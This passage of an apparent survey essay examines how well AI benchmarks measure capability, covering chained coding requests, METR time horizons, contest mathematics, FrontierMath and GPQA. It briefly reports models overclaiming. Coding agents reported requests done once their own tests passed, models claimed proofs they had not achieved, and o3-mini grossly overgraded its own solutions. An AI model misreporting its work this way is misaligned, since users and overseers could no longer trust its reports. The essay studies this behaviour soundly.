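| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 24% | 38.7% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 37% | 33.7% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 33% | 27.5% | 39.2% |

Much of the gap between 95% and 51% therefore comes from small failure rates compounding over many steps. With a 95% chance of success at each step, only 36% of chains would get through 20 steps without a failure, even if mistakes never affected later work. The models got through 39% of chains without a failure, and later repairs raised the share that were correct at the end to 51%. This compounding matters when an agent works unattended. It also means that a nearly saturated score can hide large differences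 between models. These five are within 3.3 points of each other on single requests but spread over 27.5 points on whole chains.

Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence that mistakes spread, because they compare results on the same requests. They took requests that came straight after an unnoticed failure and ran them from both the agent's code and the developers' code at that point. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code. When the agent's earlier code had passed all its tests, success on the next request was on average only about 1 point lower than on human code.

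That last result seems inconsistent with the maintainers' complaints about code quality. Untidy code may hinder human readers more than it hinders a model, or 20 requests may be too few for the untidiness to cause trouble. Tests are also the only check on the chains, so an agent could complete a chain with code that no maintainer would want.

The agents mostly failed to notice their mistakes. They wrote their own tests and reported a request as done once these passed, but the tests hardly lowered the chance of an error. Using a second agent to check the code would not have helped much either. When asked whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the ten models accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

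Telling the agent when a request had failed verification, and allowing it one attempt at a repair, did raise the share of completed chains, from 51% to 59%. The agent made more repairs when the message also named the failed test. An ordinary user who tries each new feature before asking for the next would supply some of this information, so the 51% is the completion rate for an agent that gets no feedback from a user.

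Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. Models wrote the task descriptions from the hidden tests, and other models audited them, but no people have reviewed them yet. In about 16% of the chains, all ten models failed on the first attempt, possibly because the work was hard or because the description left out a detail. The requests follow one another in the project's history, but not every request depends on the one before. Other benchmarks from 2026 also test successive requests, including those in *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) and *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). According to Cuadron and Gupta, EVOCODE-BENCH stops at the first failure, so it can't show what happens when an agent continues on broken code.

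### Scores as lengths of time

METR has a measure that takes the length of tasks into account. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR times people with the right expertise on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

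Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, T is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, P is one half. With b = 1 and a horizon of an hour, the model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In its study of merge decisions, METR applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, using the screeners' time estimates. It fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

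| Model | Tasks passing the tests, out of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon based on tests is six or seven times as long as the one based on maintainers' decisions. This gap looks far worse than the one in merge rates, partly because success falls slowly with length on these tasks, so a moderate drop in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. The maintainers' column also appears to use their raw decisions, under which even the human fixes reached only 68%. Most of the tasks fall into two time bands, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data for several of these values. METR is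 confident that the tests give longer horizons and that the gap is large, but it draws no conclusion about whether the horizons grew at different rates.

METR's usual time horizons come from other, mostly longer tasks, and are much higher. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This figure applies to tasks like those METR used, so it doesn't show that the model could do half of all jobs that take an afternoon. The SWE-bench results also show how much stricter judging can change the figure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart of rising horizons as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce.

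The trend has still been steep. METR revised its tasks in early 2026, adding longer ones and removing some with flaws. A post on the forum LessWrong after that revision, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. This means the doubling time fell from seven or eight months to under four.

At that pace, the tasks soon become too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Epoch AI and METR have since released MirrorCode, a benchmark of much longer programming tasks, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that AI systems have completed some that would take a person a week, though not the hardest. This suggests that agents don't always fail at long work. But an agent may be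 good at a week-long task with one clear specification and poor at handling 20 requests when nobody points out its mistakes. By November 2026, METR was describing the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies that use agents for their own work can count how often the agents finish it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives estimates for the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

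Somebody wanted these jobs done, so they are better evidence of usefulness than old GitHub issues. They are a worse basis for comparisons over time because researchers choose what to delegate, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed. When people learn what agents are bad at, they will stop asking for it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Growing trust has the opposite effect, because people will hand over harder work.

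OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Some OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". The survey shows how much people value the tools, but it is poor evidence of how much time they save, because the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

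The Rundown AI also describes METR's assessment of Anthropic, whose models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, agents were by then doing a lot of useful work in at least one company. But METR had no control group, and it measured improvement by benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks, so any flaws in those scores also affect the estimate.

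Merge decisions, METR's second trial and OpenAI's records all have weaknesses, but different ones, and all three suggest that agents became more useful as their scores rose. It is much harder to say how far to discount a particular score. For small fixes to well-kept Python projects, METR's reviews suggest cutting a 2025 model's test score by a little under half to compare it with human work. Nobody has repeated the reviews with late-2026 models, and the discount for other work could be very different. EconoTimes reports that within OpenAI alone, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

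## Competition mathematics: from school problems to open research questions

Mathematics allows two checks on benchmark scores that are harder to make in software. Contest organizers write new problems every year, so a model released before a contest can't have trained on them. Mathematics also has famous open problems, and no model can have copied their solutions because nobody had solved them. AI solved several of these in the autumn of 2026, and the results help us judge how well the scores of 2024 and 2025 measured capability.

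### A succession of tests

GSM8K and MATH, both from 2021, were the standard tests before the 2024 rise in scores. GSM8K has 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic, and MATH has contest problems for high-school students. By June 2024, reported scores for top models on GSM8K were above 95%, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 97.9% in January 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 report.

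The AIME, on which GPT-4o had scored 9.3% and o1 74.4%, soon stopped separating the best models too. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) lists six models between 90% and 95% on the 2025 exams, a spread that chance could produce with 30 problems. Newer tests require complete proofs or answers that are harder to find.

| Test | What it asks for | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
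| GSM8K | A whole number | – | Over 95% (June 2024) |
| MATH | A number or formula | 6.9% (2021) | 97.9% (January 2025) |
| AIME | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 9.3% (GPT-4o, 2024 papers) | 95.0% (GPT-5, 2025 papers) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six written proofs | Four problems solved (2024) | All six solved (2026) |
| FrontierMath | A number or other object that a program can check | Under 2% (late 2024) | 25.2% (reported for o3, December 2024) |
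| FrontierMath Erdős | A computer-checked proof of an open conjecture, or of its opposite | 0% (GPT-5.5) | 3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

### New problems to match the old

A model could do well on GSM8K from memory, because the problems and solutions are on the internet. To test for this, Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. In one, a man buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, and the solver must find the selling price per share ($44).

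The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each problem without seeing the answer, and dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

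The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on them, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores fell had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading developers may have kept GSM8K out of their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model.

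Memorized text was only part of the problem. Models more likely to reproduce the wording of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops was rather unlikely to reproduce it. A developer can also fit a model to a test by releasing the version that scores best, or by training on similar problems, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for GSM8K.

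### This year's contest and last year's

Balunovic and colleagues run MathArena, which tests models on contests within hours or days of the event. To look for contamination, they compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using students' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. If the top 1% of students do equally well in both years, for example, a model that matches them on one year's exams should roughly match them on the other's.

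Many models did better on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is harder and less well known, so its problems are probably rarer in training data.

These results are consistent with those for GSM1k. A model that can solve nearly every GSM8K problem gains little from having memorized some of them, but 2024 models still failed AIME problems often enough for memorization to help. Contamination probably inflates a score most when the test is near the limit of what the model can do.

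Contamination still can't explain most of the rise in 2024. Taking 20 points off o1's 74.4% leaves 54%, nearly six times GPT-4o's score. The HMMT of February 2025 is better evidence, because it took place after both models were released. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10% on it and that scores rose sharply with o1 and later reasoning models.

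However, the problems in new contests are not always new. Eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 had already appeared online in a similar form, though most of these were easy.

### A right answer and a proof

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how far apart these can be. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The problem asks for every positive whole number k such that

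( C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k ) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive whole numbers n.

With n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2^k + 1, which must be divisible by 3. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sum is 4, 6, 10 and 18, so only the even values of k pass. "All even k" is the right answer, and an automatic grader would give it full marks. But this test only rules out the odd values. The contestant still has to prove that every even k works for every n, which is most of the problem.

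*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on this problem and the other five. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution out of 7 points. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on this problem. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to its training, which rewarded a single answer in a marked box.

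DeepSeek-R1's May version scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored 2 points or less, including o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation, which got 1.2 points (3%). o1's score of 74.4% on the AIME would not, on its own, have led a reader to expect such a low result, even allowing for the harder problems.

Many of the faulty proofs came from habits that work well when only the final answer is graded. Models checked a few small cases and assumed the pattern continued, or called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

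Proofs are expensive to grade because models were also poor graders. Even with the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while experts gave them 0.9. Scores from o4-mini were closer to the experts' but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

### Gold four months later

In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The IMO's president confirmed Google's result. About 10% of the human contestants won gold, and five had perfect scores (Dawn, 2025). A Google system had solved four of the six problems the year before, but it needed two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. In 2025 both companies' systems kept to the students' time limit.

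Both companies used models that the public couldn't yet try. Balunovic and colleagues tested publicly available ones on the same IMO problems, and the best, GPT-5, got 16 points, 3 short of a bronze medal. For each problem, the model wrote 32 proofs and then picked one by comparing them in pairs. One of the graders looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection.

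That estimate supports Epoch AI's argument that the gold medals drew on an ability models already had in the spring. In March, Epoch AI had written that o3-mini seemed to have much of what it needed to solve many of the USAMO problems, and that small improvements might be enough. If so, the USAMO scores were a fair measure of what the models could produce at the time, but a poor guide to how much they still had to improve.

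By the 2026 IMO, gold no longer required a secret model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system trained by a published method that officially scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, and found all its proofs within 100 minutes. The strongest models had saturated the IMO too. Cline (2026), a company that makes a coding tool, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 in unofficial tests.

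MathArena has therefore added tests based on recent research papers, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes. Models must give final answers in one test and computer-checked proofs in another. A third, BrokenArXiv, presents models with plausible but false statements, which directly tests for the overconfidence that Petrov and colleagues found.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to challenge the best models with problems whose answers a program can grade. Mathematicians wrote original problems that take a researcher hours or days to solve, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of them. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can run Python code while it works and must submit a short program that outputs the answer. The model gets one point for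 a correct answer and none otherwise.

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 had scored over 25%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, and that Chen attributed the higher one to "aggressive test-time compute settings".

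Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computation, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems can't be the whole explanation. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set, still well below OpenAI's 25%. The rest of the gap must come mostly from the scaffold, the computation or differences between the preview and the released model.

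A dispute over funding made the December score harder to trust. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Under their contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and that most people had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

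Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been more open. It explained that OpenAI owned the first 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI would get only the questions for those 50, so that Epoch AI could test models independently, but Epoch AI was still preparing this set after OpenAI announced its result. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, told critics that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI couldn't yet vouch for it.

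OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. The 10% result fits this denial, since a model that had memorized most of the solutions should have scored far higher. But the result doesn't rule out subtler help, such as choosing between versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores. This would be difficult for an outsider to detect, and other developers could not do it.

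FrontierMath's answer key then turned out to be unreliable. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version released that June changed 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) had errors. Tier 4 was hardly better, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems.

These errors change the meaning of earlier scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that less than 70% were within reach of models at the time. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67%, so the apparent limit on AI was probably due in part to errors in the answer key. These errors could also have lowered the early scores of 2% and 25%, though they can't account for most of the failures at that level.

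Tier 4 has a similar problem with small numbers. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* lists o4-mini's 6.25% as the best score at launch in 2025. That is 3 of the 48 private problems, so an error in one answer key could change the score by a third.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the model found arrangements where this number grows like n to the power 1 + ε, with ε around 10⁻³⁸, which was enough to disprove the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 1.014.

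Much larger results followed in the autumn. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Aaronson discussed OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P = NP. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson covered the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

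Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sharply limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

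These proofs show that AI can do original mathematics, but not how often it succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) respond to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Outsiders also rarely know what an attempt cost or how much a human expert steered it. The benchmark tries to supply the missing information by testing models on 68 open conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from his website of Erdős's problems. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a budget of $300.

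The models must write their proofs in Lean, and a second program checks that they have proved the original statement without extra assumptions, so a wrong proof should almost never pass. A correct idea can still fail if the model can't express it in Lean, especially when the idea depends on known results that Lean's library lacks.

GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. At $300 an attempt, each solution cost about $10,000, counting failed attempts, which is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a good journal.

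Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled three more questions. Erdős asked one of them in 1931, about sets of numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, every group chosen from 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be smaller than any such fraction.

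Trying again helped on only a few problems. The model settled the two conjectures from the main test in all ten of its attempts, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. The chance of success evidently differs greatly between problems, so a 3% score does not mean the model has a 3% chance on any particular open question.

A separate test, First Proof, uses research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. In June 2026, the best AI system solved 6 of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, *Nature*). Expert referees judged the proofs as they would a journal submission, which avoids the need for Lean but makes the test slow and costly to repeat.

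### What the contest scores predicted

The 2024 scores correctly indicated the direction of progress. o1's improvement on short-answer contests carried over to new contests, and later models wrote good proofs and then solved open problems. Scores on new contests, such as the HMMT, were a better early sign of this progress than the AIME gains, which could be dismissed as memorized answers. By early 2025, the scores on new contests had already ruled out the simplest form of that explanation.

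Competition scores were much worse at predicting when research results would come, or how many. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on the 2026 IMO but settled none of the 68 conjectures in the Erdős benchmark. A perfect score can't show how far beyond the test a model's ability extends, and contest problems have solutions that a student can find in hours. Even the Erdős benchmark gave little sign in September that proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were weeks away. It tested models on their own, with a $300 budget, while the laboratories had unreleased models, far more computation and, in some cases, mathematicians who knew where to look.

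Human guidance mattered in the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and chose where to look next, hoping to combine two ideas, and that Claude supplied a key step near the end. Contest scores don't measure how well a model works with an expert in this way.

The rankings were also a poor guide to which models would solve which problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in May 2026 that Claude models did worse in mathematics than their general level would suggest, and in September that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks. Two months later, the most famous proof came from work with Claude.

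Several sceptical conclusions from 2025 are now out of date. Petrov and colleagues wrote that models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning", which fairly described their results in March but was no longer true by July. They also suggested that the reinforcement learning methods then in use might not be enough for tasks that need precise logic. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper. Results far more important than an ordinary paper made that judgment out of date within about a year.

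Criticisms of particular numbers have held up much better. Many models' AIME scores from 2024 were too high, the released o3 did not match its advertised FrontierMath score in Epoch AI's test, and FrontierMath's answer key contained far too many errors. Later breakthroughs don't make those measurements more accurate. Petrov and colleagues were also right that a model's claim of a proof needs checking, though Lean can now do much of the checking they expected human readers to do.

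There is also some evidence of wider use. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged help from AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. Some of this increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI, but the acknowledgments are evidence that they find the models useful, which contest scores alone could not show.

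Solving a stated problem is also only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof came to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

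## GPQA: graduate-level science questions and the comparison with experts

A computer can't check a claim about chemistry the way it can check a proof in Lean, so somebody has to know the answer, and on advanced topics few people do. Rein and colleagues, who released the science test GPQA in 2023, therefore had specialists answer each other's questions. The specialists' scores became the human standard against which AI models are compared, and Stanford HAI now lists the test under "PhD-level science questions".

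### How a question qualified

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, reports that specialists wrote the 448 questions and that other specialists, who had a PhD in the relevant field or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on each question on average.

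"Google-proof" therefore means that half an hour of searching rarely led a capable outsider to the answer. After a correction for lucky guesses, the outsiders' score of 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% to knowing 53%. The label describes what people could find with a search engine in 2023, so the answers may still be in a model's training data.

The 198 questions in the Diamond set passed a stricter filter. Both specialists who checked a question had to answer it correctly, and most of the outsiders had to get it wrong. The first condition removes questions with disputed answers, and the second removes easy or searchable ones. If the first condition were applied literally, the specialists would score 100% on Diamond, but Stanford HAI puts their score at about 81%. Diamond presumably also includes some questions where a specialist answered wrongly and then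 recognized the mistake.

### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 38.8% on Diamond in 2023, and the preview of o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, which gives the 48.9-point gain that Stanford HAI reports. Lucky guesses raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's, so this figure understates the change. The same correction for guessing lowers GPT-4's score to 18% and the o3 preview's to 84%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 83.3%, which would make the uncorrected gain 44.5 points.

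The best score reached 93% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Vals AI has stopped testing new models for its *GPQA Diamond* ranking because the scores no longer separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the last ranking, from September 2026, with 95.45%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, from a run by Epoch AI in October. The last two scores differ by a fifth of one question, and both models missed about seven of the 198 questions.

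Developers don't seem to have inflated their own results much. Epoch AI compared the scores companies reported with its own runs, using one model per company. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against Epoch AI's 84.8%, while Mistral reported 48.6% for Mistral Large, below Epoch AI's 51.3%. Both differences are about the size of the standard error or smaller. Small choices in the set-up can matter more. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing the order of the options, or the position of the correct one, usually moved Diamond scores by more than 5 points. Epoch AI runs most models through the test 16 times to average out some of the variation between runs.

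Memorized wording does not explain the scores either, at least for the models tested in *VeRA* (2026). Its pipeline produced 871 variants of the 198 Diamond questions. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. GPT-5.1 scored about 2 points lower on the variants, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 3.5 points higher. This is only moderately good evidence, because language models checked the variants' answers and *VeRA* does not use the comparison to test whether models were familiar with the questions. A model that learned the underlying fact from a leaked question might also recognize that fact in a variant.

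### Which experts?

People quote at least four different scores for human experts on GPQA.

| Score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Specialists with a PhD or working towards one | Whole set |
| 74% | The same people, after discounting errors they identified in retrospect | Whole set |
| 69.7% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| 81.2% | GPQA's own specialists | Diamond |

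The expert score of about 70% comes from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, for which the company recruited its own experts. Later rankings, such as Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), repeat the figure without citing OpenAI. Artificial Analysis presents the experts' 65% as a Diamond score, but it was measured on the whole GPQA set, so the page compares models and people on different questions.

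OpenAI's figure is probably the fairest of the four for Diamond. GPQA chose the Diamond questions partly because its specialists had answered them correctly, which raises those specialists' score. OpenAI's recruits had no such advantage, so a score some 11 points lower is about what one might expect, though they may also have tried less hard or known less. Which model first beat the experts depends on the baseline. o1 scored about 77%, above OpenAI's recruits but below GPQA's specialists, so Stanford HAI names o3 as the first. The best models now score well above every figure in the table.

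The specialists answered questions only in their own field, while a model answers questions in all three, so its score is being compared with that of a panel rather than one scientist. If the subjects were equally represented, a chemist who scored 65% in chemistry and 34% in the other two would average 44% on the whole test. By that standard GPT-4 was already close to a single PhD in 2023, although using it for research would not have suggested this. GPQA rewards breadth that no human scientist has or needs, and OpenAI cautioned that o1's result did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

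The blog From the New World argues that GPQA tests highly specific expertise rather than reasoning, because the benchmark's designers looked for questions that generalists could not solve. This describes the selection of questions well, but knowledge alone doesn't easily explain why o1 gained so much more in physics than in biology. A total score reflects both knowledge and reasoning, and a model that remembers far more than a person may need less reasoning to get the same question right.

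### What the options give away

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, discuss a question from MMLU-Pro, a broader test with ten options per question. The test-taker has to find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles in volume, reversibly and at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Nine of the options are numbers followed by "J/K" and the tenth is a bare 0, so someone who knew no thermodynamics might pick it as the odd one out. Google's Gemma 3 instead calculated 2.88 J/K for the gas alone and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

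To see how common such hints are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options without seeing the questions. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 39% on the older MMLU, where chance is 25%. GPQA's designers had taken explicit steps to prevent such hints. SuperGPQA, a larger test in the same style that people wrote with help from language models, is more vulnerable, and the small model scored 34% on it, where chance is 10%.

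Even without such hints, recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, so Chandak and colleagues gave models the Diamond questions without the options. Two of the researchers compared 792 written answers with the key and judged whether each question was specific enough to answer and had only one right answer. Of the 198 questions, 126 met both conditions. The other 72 aren't necessarily faulty, since the options can show how precise an answer has to be or which of several true answers the writer wanted. On the 126, scores fell by over 20% when models had to write the answer, and the best model scored about 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date, and the drop may not be as large for a model that scores 96%.

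Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found an even larger gap across 15 tests, including Diamond. Large models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to write an answer. Working out an answer and taking the nearest option, as Gemma did, accounted for only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The 30 to 40 points are probably too high for GPQA, because some of the other tests are much easier to game and because a program graded the written answers by strict rules, so an answer with too many digits could count as wrong. Raman and colleagues suggest having the model reason first and then showing it the options. Scores from that procedure were a good guide to how well the models did without options.

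Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, kept the answer options but made them less helpful. They combined the 20 options from five GPQA questions on the same topic into one list and had the model match each question with its answer. A model that knows the answers should score as well as before, but one that relies on ruling out three implausible options now has to rule out 19, many of which are sensible answers to the other questions.

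| Model | Four options | Pool of 20 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 56.6% | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

All 11 models that Eltahir and colleagues tested on GPQA did worse in the pooled version. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 7.5 points. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, fewer lucky guesses would explain about 3 of those points. The rest presumably comes from partial knowledge, which lets the model rule out some options but not find the answer. Eltahir and colleagues had switched off the model's longer reasoning. With it on, the model scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond in Artificial Analysis' tests, so it might also lose less in the pooled version.

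They also tested whether models can recognise that no option is correct, which ordinary multiple choice does not test. They removed the correct answer from some GPQA questions and allowed the model to reply that none fitted. The strongest model still chose one of the remaining answers for 38% of those questions.

The multiple-choice format makes scores too high as a measure of what a model can answer without seeing the options, and it may help reasoning models more than older ones. But it can't account for the rise in 2024. Even if o3 lost 20 points without the options and GPT-4 lost none, o3 would still lead by 29 points.

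### Wrong answer keys and Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answers in the key limit scores on GPQA, as they did on FrontierMath. A score of 96.4% on Diamond leaves room for only about seven, because a model that answers correctly will miss every question with a wrong key. There could be more if the model learned the wrong answers in training or made the same mistakes as the question writers. The full set probably has a higher share of faulty questions. The specialists missed 26% of it even after discounting the mistakes they identified themselves, and those misses reflect both gaps in their knowledge and bad questions.

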